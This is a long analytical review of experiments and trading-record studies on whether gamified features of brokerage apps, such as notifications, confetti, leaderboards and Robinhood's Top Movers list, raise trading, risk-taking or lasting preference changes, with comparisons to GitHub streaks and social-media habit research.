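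None of the features significantly reduced people's investment returns, but the experiment was poorly suited to detecting such losses. Each additional trade was associated with a return about 0.11 percentage points lower. On that basis, the extra trades cost people who received notifications less than a tenth of a penny each, while luck made returns vary by nearly 30 percentage points from person to person. These people lost more by typing less. They completed 3.8 fewer tasks and so gave up 3.8p, a quarter of what the control group earned by typing.

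All four features reduced typing, including the two that did not significantly increase the number of trades. The researchers infer that people spent longer on the trading screen, but not because they were studying the investments. None of the features significantly increased how often participants tapped a button to see an investment's past performance and risk score, and people who saw flashing prices tapped it 10% less. A company that measures engagement by time spent could therefore count a feature as a success for increasing that time, even if the feature didn't change how much customers traded or learned.

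### Who responded most

Gathergood and colleagues asked participants three standard questions about interest, inflation and diversification. About 13% answered at most one correctly, and the researchers classed them as having low financial literacy. Their regression implies that the leaderboard raised trading by about 28% in this group and by about 1% among everyone else. Flashing prices also had a larger effect on the low-literacy group. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for age and gender.

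The two features that raised trading overall had a larger effect on women than on men. Notifications raised trading by about 17% among women and 5% among men, and the points and prize draw raised it by about 18% among women and 6% among men. Participants under 35 ended with riskier portfolios when they saw any feature except flashing prices, though the sample as a whole did not. The result for younger participants matters because many new users of trading apps are young.

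However, the researchers made many such comparisons. For the number of trades alone, they checked six traits against four features, or 24 combinations. Five were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and chance alone would produce about one. Some groups are probably more susceptible than others, but any one of these results could be a fluke. The effect on people with low financial literacy is the most credible, partly because Chapkovski and his coauthors found a similar pattern in a different experiment.

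### Does the app change people, or attract them?

In a randomized experiment by Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican, reported in *Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior*, participants traded a virtual asset over several rounds. Confetti and badges, which the researchers call "hedonic" gamification because they make trading more enjoyable, raised trading volume by 5.17% on average. The researchers also found out whether each participant preferred a gamified platform or a plain one, which let them study self-selection, something most experiments only try to eliminate.

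The researchers found that self-selection accounted for 70% of the difference in trading between gamified and plain platforms, and the features for 30%. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people who prefer a plain platform make 100 trades on it, while people who prefer a gamified platform make 120 trades on that one. A regulator comparing the two might attribute the whole gap of 20 trades to features such as confetti and badges. But if the people who prefer the gamified platform make 114 trades even when researchers give them the plain one, then 14 of the 20 extra trades come from differences between the two groups, and six come from the features.

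In this example, a regulator who attributed the whole gap to the design would overstate its effect more than threefold. This is a serious problem for surveys that compare users of different apps. The FCA had surveyed 3,000 users of five firms' apps and found that people whose apps had more of these features traded more often and showed more signs of problem gambling. Gathergood and colleagues acknowledge that the survey could not establish cause, so they ran an experiment.

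The 70/30 split may not hold for Robinhood or other brokers. In the experiment, people chose between platforms that differed in their game elements. Real customers also choose a broker because of its fees, its advertising or a friend's recommendation, so self-selection could account for a larger or smaller share of the gap.

Gamified features can still be responsible for increased trading when users choose the app themselves. People with lower financial literacy were more likely to prefer the gamified platform, and the features had a larger effect on people who preferred them. According to Gathergood and colleagues, trading volume in that group rose by 12.5%, more than twice the average increase. A gamified app may therefore increase trading most among the people most drawn to it. The features may also bring such people into the market, an effect that an experiment would miss if it recruited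 everyone in advance.

People who preferred the plain platform tended to be contrarian, selling after prices rose and buying after prices fell. Those who preferred gamification made "noisy" trades that followed a less consistent strategy.

### The same notification can inform or mislead

Chapkovski and colleagues also tested notifications about price trends. According to Gathergood and colleagues, the price changed every five seconds, and a notification appeared whenever it had risen or fallen three times in a row. In some cases past price changes did not affect future ones, so these notifications contained no useful information. If a price is equally likely to rise or fall each time, the chance of a fourth rise after three in a row is still one half.

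Some participants understood this and correctly ignored the notifications. Others believed that a price that had risen three times was due to fall, so they sold after rises and bought after falls. The notifications helped people with accurate beliefs learn but reinforced the mistakes of people with inaccurate beliefs.

This complicates the debate over whether notifications inform or exploit customers, because the same accurate message can help one person and mislead another. An A/B test that counted only trades would not show this difference, but a broker could look for it by asking customers what they expect the price to do next.

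### Has anyone tested confetti alone?

Confetti is the most famous feature of these apps, but it has rarely been tested alone. Neither the two Ontario experiments nor the FCA's included it, although the FCA's prize draw began with a congratulatory message. Chapkovski and colleagues combined confetti with badges, so their experiment can't show how much of the 5.17% came from each.

Broihanne's experiment came closest. From the end of the fourth round, one group of students saw falling confetti and messages such as "Well done!", while other groups received badges with no monetary value. Some groups earned badges for the balance in their risky account and others for the balance in their safe account. Some saw only their own badges, while others also learned how many everyone had earned.

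The table shows the average share of money that students put in the risky asset. The control group reduced its share slightly over time, so the last column subtracts that change from the other groups' changes.

| What students saw after round four | Rounds 1–4 | Rounds 5–16 | Change relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (control) | 49.6% | 47.5% | – |
| Confetti and praise | 57.3% | 58.1% | +2.9 points |
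| Private badges for the risky account | 52.6% | 54.0% | +3.5 points |
| Public badges for the risky account | 52.5% | 55.6% | +5.1 points |
| Private badges for the safe account | 51.5% | 47.4% | −2.0 points |
| Public badges for the safe account | 53.9% | 51.1% | −0.7 points |

Broihanne concluded that badges pushed people toward whatever they rewarded, while confetti had no effect on risk-taking. The conclusion about badges is plausible and would mean that a broker could use them to encourage caution as well as risk. But it depends on comparing each group with its own earlier choices. Relative to the control group, the confetti group changed almost as much as the group with private badges for risk, and the badges for safety had little effect. Each group had only about fifty students, so chance could easily explain differences of this size. The confetti group was also taking more risk than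 the control group before it saw any confetti, which makes its results harder to interpret.

Even a much larger version of this experiment would not settle the argument about Robinhood, because it combined confetti with praise, and the confetti fell while the computer drew the result of the round, not when someone placed a trade. Each student made one decision per round, so Broihanne could measure how much risk they took but not whether they traded more often. None of these experiments shows how confetti alone affects the number of trades.

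### Why a session can't reveal a lasting change

The FCA's experiment credibly tests whether notifications increased trading while they were appearing, but the extra trades could have come from attention, beliefs, impulse or a new preference.

To look for a lasting change, researchers would need to remove the feature and keep measuring. For instance, the FCA could have invited its participants back a week later, given everyone the plain app and checked whether the gap of 1.5 trades remained.

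An earlier experiment by Chapkovski and his coauthors included a rough version of this test. As Broihanne describes it, 605 participants had to decide when to sell an asset whose price kept rising until it suddenly crashed to zero. Each played both with and without confetti, badges and encouraging messages. These features led people to take more risk, and the effect was 3.5 times as large among those who started with the features as among those who started with the plain version.

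This could mean that the features did not create a lasting appetite for risk, which would have carried over to the plain version and made the difference smaller for people who had the features first. But practice could also produce this pattern. If the features raised risk-taking by nine points and experience of crashes lowered it by five, people who lost the features would take 14 points less risk and people who gained them would take only four points more, which is also a ratio of 3.5. The test also covered only a single session, and a taste for trading might take months to develop.

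Paying participants according to their final balance creates another difficulty. It gives everyone a reason to invest carefully, which makes mistakes easier to identify, but it also gives them a goal that the app has little chance to change. Someone who came to enjoy trading for its own sake would look the same as someone who was trading badly. Some of the FCA's participants, who averaged 13.6 trades, may have traded because it was more fun than typing, which would have been a sensible choice with 50p at stake.

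Researchers could learn more by asking people what they want. The students in Broihanne's experiment rated their general willingness to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10 after the game. Comparing those ratings between the groups would show whether a feature had changed what people said about themselves, though only minutes after they had used it. Gathergood and colleagues ask whether consumers know that these features affect their trading, and whether they would be content with the effect if they did. Their experiment did not address this question about meta-preferences.

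Short experiments could also overstate or understate long-term effects. Gathergood and colleagues cite research from outside finance showing that celebratory messages can lose their appeal as the novelty wears off. If the same happens in trading apps, confetti might matter on someone's first day but hardly at all by the third month. Notifications could instead have a stronger effect over time if people got into the habit of opening the app whenever their phone buzzed.

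## Records of real trades

Researchers can sometimes measure a feature's effect without assigning it at random. They look for a rule or an accident that gives the feature to some investors but not others, or applies it to some stocks but not similar ones. For example, if a broker sends an alert when a stock has risen 5%, a stock that has risen 4.9% makes a good comparison. These studies cover real accounts, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, and investors with far more than 50p at stake. But the researchers have to argue that the two groups don't otherwise differ, and they can seldom be sure.

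### Robinhood's holder counts

Until August 2020, Robinhood published the number of customers who held each stock, and a website called Robintrack saved the figures about once an hour. On the afternoon of August 3, 2020, for instance, 645,535 customers held Apple. In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2020) used the counts from May 2018 onward to study what drew customers to particular stocks.

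A holder count doesn't show who the holders are or how much each one owns, and it doesn't change when an existing holder buys more. For comparison, the researchers used a database of trades across the US market. They identified retail investors' trades by price, because market makers often fill those orders at a fraction of a cent better than the quoted price.

Robinhood's customers crowded into the same stocks more than other retail investors did. On an average day, ten stocks accounted for 35% of their net buying, compared with 24% for retail investors generally. Selling was less concentrated, with ten stocks accounting for 25% among Robinhood's customers and 14% among retail investors generally. The difference between buying and selling fits the idea that attention drives purchases, since an investor can buy any stock she notices but can usually sell only what she owns.

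The app may not have caused the crowding. About half of Robinhood's customers were first-time investors, who may be more easily drawn to stocks in the news, and many customers read the same Reddit forums. The researchers therefore looked for patterns that the app's design would produce.

### Rises and falls on one list

Robinhood's "Top Movers" list showed the 20 stocks whose prices had changed most since the previous day's close, with gainers and losers mixed together. Most financial websites list the two separately and tend to display gainers more prominently. People also search Google for "top gainers today" more than twice as often as for "top losers today". If the list influenced what Robinhood's customers bought, they should have bought big losers about as readily as big gainers, while other investors should have favored the gainers.

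Barber and colleagues found that among retail investors generally, a stock that had fallen sharply attracted at least 133 fewer net purchases than one that had risen by a similar amount. The difference was as large as the effect of dropping ten places in the ranking. Robinhood's customers bought both kinds about equally. Because the general figures include Robinhood's customers, the contrast with other brokers' customers was probably larger.

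Another possible explanation is that Robinhood attracted more investors who buy after a stock falls, expecting the price to recover, than other brokers did. Its customers would then have bought big losers even without the list.

### The $300 million cutoff

A more convincing test used Robinhood's disclosure that the list included only companies with a market value above $300 million. A company worth slightly less could have an equally large price move and not appear on the list.

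In an invented example, shares of two companies, Alder and Birch, both open 9% higher one morning. Alder is worth $310 million and Birch $290 million, so only Alder can appear on the list. By the end of the day, Alder has gained 140 holders on Robinhood and Birch has gained 40.

Some of that gap of 100 may exist because larger companies tend to attract more buyers. The researchers can estimate how much by looking at other companies on each side of the cutoff. Suppose that every additional $10 million in value brings two more holders. A company just below $300 million would gain 42 holders, and one just above it would gain 138. The remaining gap, 96 holders, is the estimated effect of the list. This method, called a *regression discontinuity*, assumes that nothing else that affects buying changes abruptly at the cutoff.

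The main estimate in the real data was also 96 extra holders, based on a comparison of big movers worth between $250 million and $350 million. Barber and colleagues ran twelve versions of the test, with wider ranges of company size and different ways of adjusting for it. The estimates ran from 49 to 247 extra holders, and nine of the twelve were statistically significant at the usual threshold. They found no jump when they tried a false cutoff at $250 million. So the list probably attracted buyers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

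The researchers did not have copies of the actual list, so they reconstructed it from overnight price changes. Because the real list changed throughout the day, some of the stocks they treated as listed may have dropped off by mid-morning, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. A more serious concern is that some Robinhood customers could have used another website's stock filter with the same $300 million cutoff, since investors often use that figure to separate "micro-cap" from "small-cap" companies.

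Still, this is the best evidence from trading records that part of Robinhood's design changed what people bought. The test compares stocks rather than people, and the same customers could have bought either Alder or Birch, so the tendency of eager traders to choose Robinhood can't explain the difference. Barber, Huang and colleagues also became slightly firmer about the app's role. They wrote in their draft that its features "can" partly drive this kind of trading, and in the *Journal of Finance* version (2022) that the features do.

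The test does not show that the list made anyone trade more. Customers who bought Alder might otherwise have bought something else, as in the Ontario experiment, where a list changed which stocks people traded but not how much they traded.

### When the app stopped working

Robinhood had three outages in 2020 that stopped customers from trading stocks. The longest lasted almost the whole trading day on March 2. Investors who used other brokers could trade normally, so any unusual drop in retail trading that day roughly measures what Robinhood's customers would have traded.

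Barber and colleagues compared the drop across three groups of stocks. One group was the 50 stocks most likely to attract a sudden rush of buyers, according to a statistical model that used signs such as large price moves, heavy trading and web searches.

| Stocks | Average retail share of trades | Change on March 2 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.1% | −0.7 points | 6% |
| 50 most popular on Robinhood | 14.6% | −5.2 points | 36% |
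| 50 likeliest to attract a rush | 17.7% | −4.9 points | 28% |

The result for attention-grabbing stocks is less independent than it looks because the model also used Robinhood customers' own recent buying to predict the next rush. We would therefore expect those customers to account for an unusually large share of trading in the stocks it picked. A shorter outage on March 3 produced a similar pattern, but one in June reduced the retail share by nearly as much in all stocks (0.7 points) as in the attention-grabbing ones (0.8 points).

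An outage also blocks the entire broker, including its lists, notifications and order placement. The March results show that Robinhood's customers traded attention-grabbing stocks heavily, but not whether the app caused this or Robinhood attracted people who already traded that way.

Holder counts from ordinary days support the link with attention. Ardia and Cenesizoglu (2025), in *Examining High-Frequency Patterns in Robinhood Users' Trading Behavior*, analyzed hourly counts and found that the number of holders rose more after extreme price moves than after moderate ones. The number responded only to earlier price changes, not to those in the same period, which suggests that the price moves attracted the buyers rather than the reverse.

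### Did the customers lose money?

To measure the cost of crowding into the same stocks, Barber and colleagues identified the stocks whose number of Robinhood holders grew by the largest percentage each day. They found 4,884 such buying rushes, or about nine a day. The median rush added about 290 holders.

Over the next 20 trading days, the average *abnormal return* on these stocks was −4.7%. An abnormal return is a stock's return minus the market's, so if the market rose 1% in that month, these stocks fell 3.7% on average. Larger rushes were followed by lower returns. When the number of holders grew by at least 10% in a day, the average abnormal return was −1.8%. In the 45 cases where it grew by at least 750%, the average was −19.6%.

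The price probably falls back because a crowd of buyers has pushed it too high. This should happen mainly in small companies, where relatively few buyers can move the price, and the researchers found no negative abnormal returns in companies worth more than $1 billion. Other traders may have noticed the pattern. Short selling, a bet that a price will fall, was much heavier than usual in the stocks that Robinhood's customers rushed into.

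Customers who bought early did not make enough to offset the losses of those who bought late. The researchers compared the average prices at which Robinhood's customers bought and sold. They estimated that customers as a group did about 5.5% worse in an average rush than if they had traded an S&P 500 fund on the same days.

These losses followed rushes of every kind, including those that began with a news story or a Reddit post, so they don't measure what the Top Movers list cost people. In 73% of cases, retail investors in general were rushing into the same stock on the same day. The list could still have contributed, since the 96 extra holders in the cutoff test are about a third of the number who joined the median rush.

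Despite these losses, Robinhood's customers do not appear to have done badly overall. *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd* (Welch, 2022) used the holder counts to build a portfolio that represented all customers together. From mid-2018 to mid-2020 it had "good timing and good alpha", where alpha is the return beyond what standard models predict for an investment's risk. Customers had bought more during the crash of March 2020 and profited when the market recovered. Barber and colleagues did not find a reliably positive alpha, but they agree that customers as a whole did not underperform standard benchmarks.

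The two results are compatible because stocks bought in the rushes were a small part of what customers owned. On an average day, the rushes added about 10,000 holders, while customers had almost 15 million stock positions. A month of rushes would amount to about 1.4% of positions. If all positions were the same size, losing 4.7% on those positions would lower the overall return by less than 0.1 percentage points.

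That average could hide a lot of variation. Most customers' money may have been in large companies like Apple, while a minority chased one small stock after another and lost heavily. Holder counts can't identify that minority. Robinhood stopped publishing the counts in August 2020, saying that other people's reports of the data could be "misconstrued or misunderstood", so researchers can't use them to repeat these tests on the current app.

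### Notifications at 5%

Robinhood also sends some notifications by a fixed rule. The app notifies a customer when a stock she owns or follows has risen or fallen 5% during the day, unless she has turned that alert off. Moss (2022), in *How Do Brokerages' Digital Engagement Practices Affect Retail Investor Information Processing*, compared retail trading in the 15 minutes before and after a stock crossed that threshold.

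A large price move attracts traders even without a notification. To account for this, Moss used the trading of non-retail traders, who would react to the price but not to a message from Robinhood. After this adjustment, the number of retail trades was still about 25% higher in the 15 minutes after the notification. Moss also checked moves of 4%, which trigger no message, and moves during Robinhood's outages. Both checks supported the conclusion that the notifications had caused the increase.

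The 25% figure covers customers of all brokers, although only Robinhood's received the message. Barber and colleagues put Robinhood's share of daily trades at the largest retail brokers at roughly 30% in June 2020. If that share applied here and Robinhood's customers made all the extra trades, their trading rose by about 80%. But few people trade a given stock in any 15 minutes, and the average increase in the first 15 minutes after the notification was six to eight trades per stock. Moss estimates that only 1% of the Robinhood customers who owned the stock traded in the hour after the notification.

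Notifications raised trading by only 11% in the FCA's simulated app, but that experiment counted all the trades in a session. Some of the extra trades in a 15-minute window may be ones that customers would otherwise have made that evening. Notifications could produce the same spike just by changing when people trade, without raising anyone's total for the year.

More surprisingly, sales made up 75% of the additional trades after a stock rose 5%, and purchases made up 83% after it fell 5%. A reminder that the stock existed would give owners no obvious reason to sell after rises and buy after falls, so they seem to have used the information in the notification. Perhaps they expected the price to swing back, or had already decided to sell once they had made a certain profit.

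Customers also seem to use company information as the app displays it. Robinhood draws expected and actual earnings per share as dots on a chart and scales the chart to the last four quarters, so a small difference can look large. Moss found that customers sold less after a rise when the chart made the latest earnings look better than expected. They did not respond to the measure that accounting researchers prefer, which compares the earnings surprise with the share price. It is unclear whether all this made their trades better or worse. Retail investors' trades predicted the following week's returns about as well after the notifications as before.

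### Messages and leverage

A notification might also affect how much risk people take. Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *Attention Triggers and Investors' Risk-Taking*, studied a UK-licensed broker whose customers trade contracts for difference. The value of each contract follows the price of a stock, and the customer chooses how much leverage to use, up to ten. With a leverage of five, a $100 stake gains or loses as much as $500 of the stock would. Customers set the leverage separately for each trade, so the researchers could distinguish the risk a person chose from the riskiness of the stock in the notification.

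In February 2017 the broker began sending short messages such as "$HRI shares up over 5.0%", and it sent more than 20 million over the next 13 months. Recipients traded the stock within 24 hours of only 1.39% of the messages, and half of those trades came within about 80 minutes.

The broker sent each message to only some of its customers, which gave the researchers a comparison group. Suppose recipients' average leverage rose from 6.0 to 6.3 after the message, while the average for people who traded the same stock without receiving it rose from 5.5 to 5.6. The estimated effect of the message is the difference between the two increases, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Economists call this a *difference-in-differences* comparison. It works even if recipients took more risk than other customers to begin with, as they did at this broker, but it assumes that without the message, both groups' leverage would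 have changed by the same amount.

The actual estimate was 0.19, or 19 percentage points, and Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2022) report the same figure in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. On a $100 stake, that is $19 more exposure to the stock, so a 5% fall in the price would cost the customer about a dollar more. The effect on a single trade is modest, but the messages contained no new information, and the researchers also found that recipients traded more and took larger positions.

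The main concern with this result is that the broker chose who received each message and may have picked people who were about to take more risk anyway. It was more likely to message customers who had recently looked at the stock's page. Arnold and colleagues checked whether recipients also raised their leverage in stocks that the message did not mention, and subtracted any such change. They also excluded people who had looked up the stock in the previous week. Finally, they compared each recipient's trading with the same person's earlier trading in the same stock, after a similar price move but before the broker started sending messages. The effect remained in each analysis. The broker could still have chosen recipients using information that none of these checks captured.

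Messages raised leverage by about 20 points among men and 7 points among women, and the figure for women could have been due to chance. The effect was also stronger among younger and less experienced customers. In the FCA's experiment, however, notifications increased the number of trades more among women than among men. Notifications could plausibly lead women to trade more often and men to take bigger risks, but the two studies also involved very different people and products, which could explain the difference.

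### Alerts that customers or algorithms choose

Liu, Chen and Wen studied a Taiwanese investment platform that let customers set their own alerts for when a price reached a chosen level. They compared 932 customers who used the alerts with others who did not, and found that alerts reduced returns by about 2% a year, according to The Irish Times' *Price alerts will make you poorer not richer* (2023). The researchers attributed the lower returns to overconfidence, which they said led people to trade too much.

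Users chose whether to turn on the alerts, and those who did tended to be speculators who sold their investments sooner and tolerated larger losses. Someone planning to trade more has a good reason to want alerts, so part of the 2% could reflect those plans. This self-selection makes the Taiwanese result weaker causal evidence than Moss's, even though it covers a much longer period and measures something that matters more to customers.

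Newer research studies notifications that software chooses for each person. Chen's *Push to Read and Trade* examines mobile news alerts from a platform whose recommender system matches stories to investors. When investors received an alert, they spent longer reading the news and were more likely to click on the stock, particularly if they already owned or followed it. But the recommender tends to send people stories about stocks they are already tracking. An investor who buys a stock after an alert may therefore have been about to buy it anyway, and the better the software predicts what investors want, the harder it is to measure the alert's effect.

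### Changes to screens and apps

A Chinese broker once made the price that customers had paid for each stock more prominent on screen. Frydman and Wang (2020), in *The Impact of Salience on Investor Behavior*, found that this strengthened the *disposition effect*, the tendency to sell winning stocks and hold on to losing ones, by 17%. Customers already had access to the purchase price, so new information can't easily explain the change.

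The order in which a broker displays stocks can affect trading even if nobody designed or A/B tested it to influence customers. On some Chinese trading screens, each stock's listing code determines its position. Chen, An and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Spillover in Asset Pricing*, found that stocks displayed next to recent winners had higher returns in the following week and lost those gains later. People who have just made money tend to trade more, and they apparently notice the neighboring stock while looking at the winner.

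Other studies consider a whole app or platform. *Fintech Platforms and Mutual Fund Distribution*, by Hong, Lu and Pan, found that investors became more likely to chase funds with high recent returns when mutual funds joined Chinese online platforms. Because the funds joined at different times, the researchers could compare those already on a platform with those not yet on one. *Smartphone Trading Technology, Investor Behavior, and Mutual Fund Performance* studied customers of a large investment adviser that had released a trading app. Customers who adopted the app paid more attention to their investments, traded more and reacted more strongly to short-term returns. But the app combined easier trading with new prompts and displays, so this result can't show which part mattered.

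*Gamification of Stock Trading: Losers and Winners*, a 2024 paper summarized in LeCompte's *Stock Trading as a Game*, comes closer to isolating the effect of game-like features. It covered 1,419 updates to the apps of 17 American brokers between 2018 and 2021. Retail traders' cumulative returns were 28% lower after updates that added game-like features than after updates that fixed bugs. Bug fixes are a sensible comparison because they change the app without making it more exciting. However, brokers decide when to release new features, and they may do so when interest in trading is already high and prices are about to fall back.

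### Attention alone could explain most of this

A list, an alert or a neighboring winner makes investors notice a stock, and some of them buy it. They could do this without any change in what they want. Attention would be enough to explain the cutoff test, the Chinese listing codes and the rushes into small companies.

It doesn't explain why Robinhood's customers sold after rises and bought after falls, but existing beliefs or habits could. These investors are also less simple than the attention account might suggest. The SEC sometimes sends companies "comment letters" questioning their disclosures, and Mahony, writing for City St George's, University of London, reports research showing that Robinhood's users make fast trading decisions in response. The letters are complex and arrive on no fixed schedule, so investors have to watch for them.

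Of these results, the increase in leverage looks most like a change in what people want, because accepting more leverage means accepting more risk. But the increase was largest right after the message and faded over the next 24 hours, which fits a passing impulse better. Arnold and colleagues found that recipients who kept trading the stock in the following weeks used more leverage than customers who had received no message. But the recipients had also used more leverage before the message, so this gap isn't evidence of a lasting change.

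Trading records can also make a choice look like a settled preference. WSU's *Robinhood users target simplicity in choosing stocks* (2026), a university news release, describes research by Mario Reyes and Ruixue Gao that found Robinhood users prefer simple stocks. That may well be right in the economist's sense of revealed preference. But Robinhood's app offered five charting indicators when Barber and colleagues studied it, while the rival broker TD Ameritrade offered 489. Customers may have come to Robinhood because they like simplicity, or they may choose simple stocks because the app gives them little help with complicated ones.

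Losses don't show why someone trades either. If Denise, the invented customer from earlier, loses $200 a year by trading on alerts, she may have mistaken beliefs about her own skill, or she may enjoy trading and consider $200 a fair price for a hobby. The broker's records would look the same in both cases. Even complete account records would mainly help show whether she keeps trading after the alerts stop, which is a different question.

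## Surveys and follow-up studies of lasting change

If an app has changed what Denise wants, the change should outlast the feature that caused it, carry over to other platforms, and show in what she says she wants. None of these signs is conclusive alone, but finding all three in the same people would be far stronger evidence than an extra trade or two during a session.

Researchers have looked for these signs separately, and mostly outside finance. Two of the studies below concern investors. The others concern software developers, social media users and television viewers, so they are better evidence of what kinds of lasting change are possible than of what trading apps do.

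### The FCA's survey of app users

The FCA's survey of app users, by Hayes and colleagues, covered four trading apps with varying numbers of the features that worried the regulator. A fifth app, from a more traditional investment platform, had none of these features and served as a comparison.

The survey tried to compare what people wanted with what they did. Participants reported their actual investments and made a hypothetical investment decision, which the researchers used to classify their appetite for risk. The researchers counted people with a low or medium appetite who had bought a high-risk product, such as cryptocurrency, as investing potentially beyond their risk appetite. Almost half of the customers on two of the apps, both of which sold cryptocurrency, were in this group. The proportion was much lower on apps that didn't sell it, though still higher than on the comparison app.

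Some of the difference between apps therefore reflects what they sold rather than how they presented it. The classification also depended on the type of product, not the amount invested, so a cautious saver who had put £20 into bitcoin could count.

This measure is also poorly suited to detecting a change in preferences, because it relies on a gap between what people say they want and what they do. If an app gave its customers a real taste for risk, their hypothetical choices would become riskier along with their investments, so the gap would close and the app would look harmless. A wide gap suggests impulse or misunderstanding rather than a change in preferences.

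The researchers also adapted the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard questionnaire with items such as "Have you bet more than you could really afford to lose?", to ask about investing. About 1 in 27 participants scored in the range for problem gambling, similar to the 1 in 29 among online gamblers. More than one in five scored as either problem gamblers or "at risk", and this share was higher on apps with more of the features. One of the 20 users the researchers interviewed in depth said that an app "feels more like a sports betting app".

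The link between features and risk of problem gambling remained after the researchers controlled for demographics. But people of the same age and income can differ greatly in how much they enjoy betting, and those who enjoy it more may choose apps with more of these features. Such self-selection explained most of the gap between platforms in the experiment by Chapkovski and his coauthors. With only five apps, it would also be hard to separate the effect of the features from other differences between the companies.

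Surveying people when they open an account and again six months later would help show whether a trading app raises their gambling scores. If customers of the busiest app already had high scores on their first day, the app could not have caused those scores.

### The same investors on other devices

*Smart(Phone) Investing?* (Kalda, Loos and colleagues, 2021) avoids much of this problem by comparing what each investor bought on a phone with what they bought on other platforms, mainly computers, in the same month. The study covers the trades of more than 18,000 customers of two German banks who had used the banks' mobile apps.

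People took more risk when they traded on their phones. They were 5.6 percentage points more likely to buy "lottery-type" assets, which are cheap and volatile and offer a small chance of a very large gain. Such assets had made up about 12% of these customers' purchases before they started trading by phone. The customers were also 8.7 percentage points more likely to buy one of the past year's best-performing assets.

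Kalda and colleagues found that after people's first trade on a phone, their trades elsewhere became slightly riskier on five of six measures, including volatility and the share of lottery-type assets. If investors had simply moved their gambles to their phones, their trades elsewhere should have become safer, but the study found no sign of this. The researchers suggest that investors learned behaviors on their phones and carried them over to other devices.

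This is the closest thing to evidence of carry-over in trading, but it is weak. People chose when to start using the app, and someone who had recently become keener on risk might have installed it for that reason. The researchers therefore ran a second test at one bank, which had released its app for iPhones and Android phones at different times that customers did not control. Five of the six effects on other devices were very small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Many customers didn't start using the app as soon as it came out, which would have diluted any effect, and some small increases did appear later. In a January 2021 abstract, Kalda and colleagues had stated without qualification that investors bought riskier assets on other platforms too, but by July they wrote only that this happened "if anything".

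The main result is a reason to doubt that phones gave people a general taste for risk. People with such a taste should also buy volatile stocks on a computer, but these investors behaved quite differently on the two devices within the same month. The effects were also around two and a half times as large after 5 p.m. as during market hours. The researchers attribute this to quick, intuitive decisions by people who are tired or relaxing, an explanation that fits impulse better than a settled preference.

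The difference between devices was about the same in the first quarter after a customer's first phone trade as more than two years later, so novelty can't explain it. But these customers still had the app, so the researchers could not tell whether the effect would have lasted without it.

Lists and alerts may not have been the main cause either. The effects remained strong when Kalda and colleagues excluded each day's 100 biggest winners and 100 biggest losers, and when they looked only at mutual funds, which the apps did not feature in this way. They could not see exactly what the apps had displayed over the years, so they could not rule out the influence of every prompt. If phones encourage risky trades mainly by being within reach, removing a list of top movers would do little to prevent those trades.

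### After the streak counters disappeared

GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, unintentionally tested what happens when a game-like feature is removed. Each user's profile used to show one counter for the current run of consecutive days on which the person had contributed something and another for their longest run. GitHub removed both counters without warning on May 19, 2016.

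Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, reconstructed the daily activity of 433,138 developers on GitHub, which removed streak counters from user profiles in May 2016. Many developers abandoned long streaks in the weeks after the removal, and long streaks were still less common a year later. Of the streaks that began in early 2016 and lasted at least two weeks, 4.4% went on to exceed 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began in early 2017.

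Developers also did less to keep their counters going. In streaks of 60 days or more, the share of days with exactly one contribution fell from 36% to 32%. Before the change, such days were most common near the end of long streaks, which suggests that people were doing the minimum to keep their counters from resetting to zero. Weekend work also fell slightly.

If the counters had taught developers to value working every day, more of them should have kept doing so without them. The decline suggests that many had been working for the number. Moldon and colleagues cite similar research on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Users there changed their behavior when they were close to earning a badge and soon returned to old habits.

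Some developers did continue. More than 1,600 people in the data had copied a template for a challenge to write code on 100 days in a row. Many of them gave up when the counters disappeared, but others still reached 100 days, and many of those then stopped before day 105. They seem to have had their own goal, which the counter helped them pursue but did not create.

GitHub removed the streak counters for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group that kept them, and something else may have reduced long streaks between 2016 and 2017. The removal was also incomplete, because a determined developer could still count the days on the calendar of daily activity that profiles displayed. GitHub activity can also help someone get a job, which trading rarely does. The study is still useful because it measured behavior for a year after a feature was removed, which none of the studies of trading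 apps has done.

### A habit that outlasts its cause

Behavior sometimes persists after its original cause is gone. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed software on their phones to record how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

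While the payments lasted, this group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks after the payments stopped, about a third of the original effect, and 12 minutes a day in the next three weeks, about a fifth.

The researchers explain this with a model in which each person has a *habit stock*, a running total of past use that gradually fades. If *x* is use in one three-week period and *s* is the stock at its start, the stock at the start of the next period is

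*s*(next) = ρ × (*s* + *x*),

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much carries over. The larger the stock, the more a person gains from each additional minute of use. Suppose ρ is 0.5. An extra 40 minutes a day now adds 20 to the stock in the next period and, if nothing else changes, 10 in the one after that. A person who cuts down for three weeks therefore finds the apps less appealing for a while.

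By this account, a habit is a kind of preference shift, since past use changes how a person ranks an hour on Facebook against an hour of something else. But the formula also describes someone who opens Facebook automatically and would be just as happy doing something else, and screen time records can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

The researchers therefore also studied what people wanted. At the start, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, fewer than 1% said too little, and the rest said too much. A randomly chosen group received a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Nobody paid them to use it, but 78% set limits strict enough to affect them and kept those limits until the end of the study. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks with the tool.

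The model represents this as *temptation*, an extra pull to use the app that people feel only in the moment and, when planning ahead, would rather not act on. Allcott and colleagues estimate that temptation, amplified by habit, accounts for 31% of participants' use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. Unlike the demand for limits, this figure depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how strongly people respond to incentives. In a policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that the amount is below 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and above an hour for 32%.

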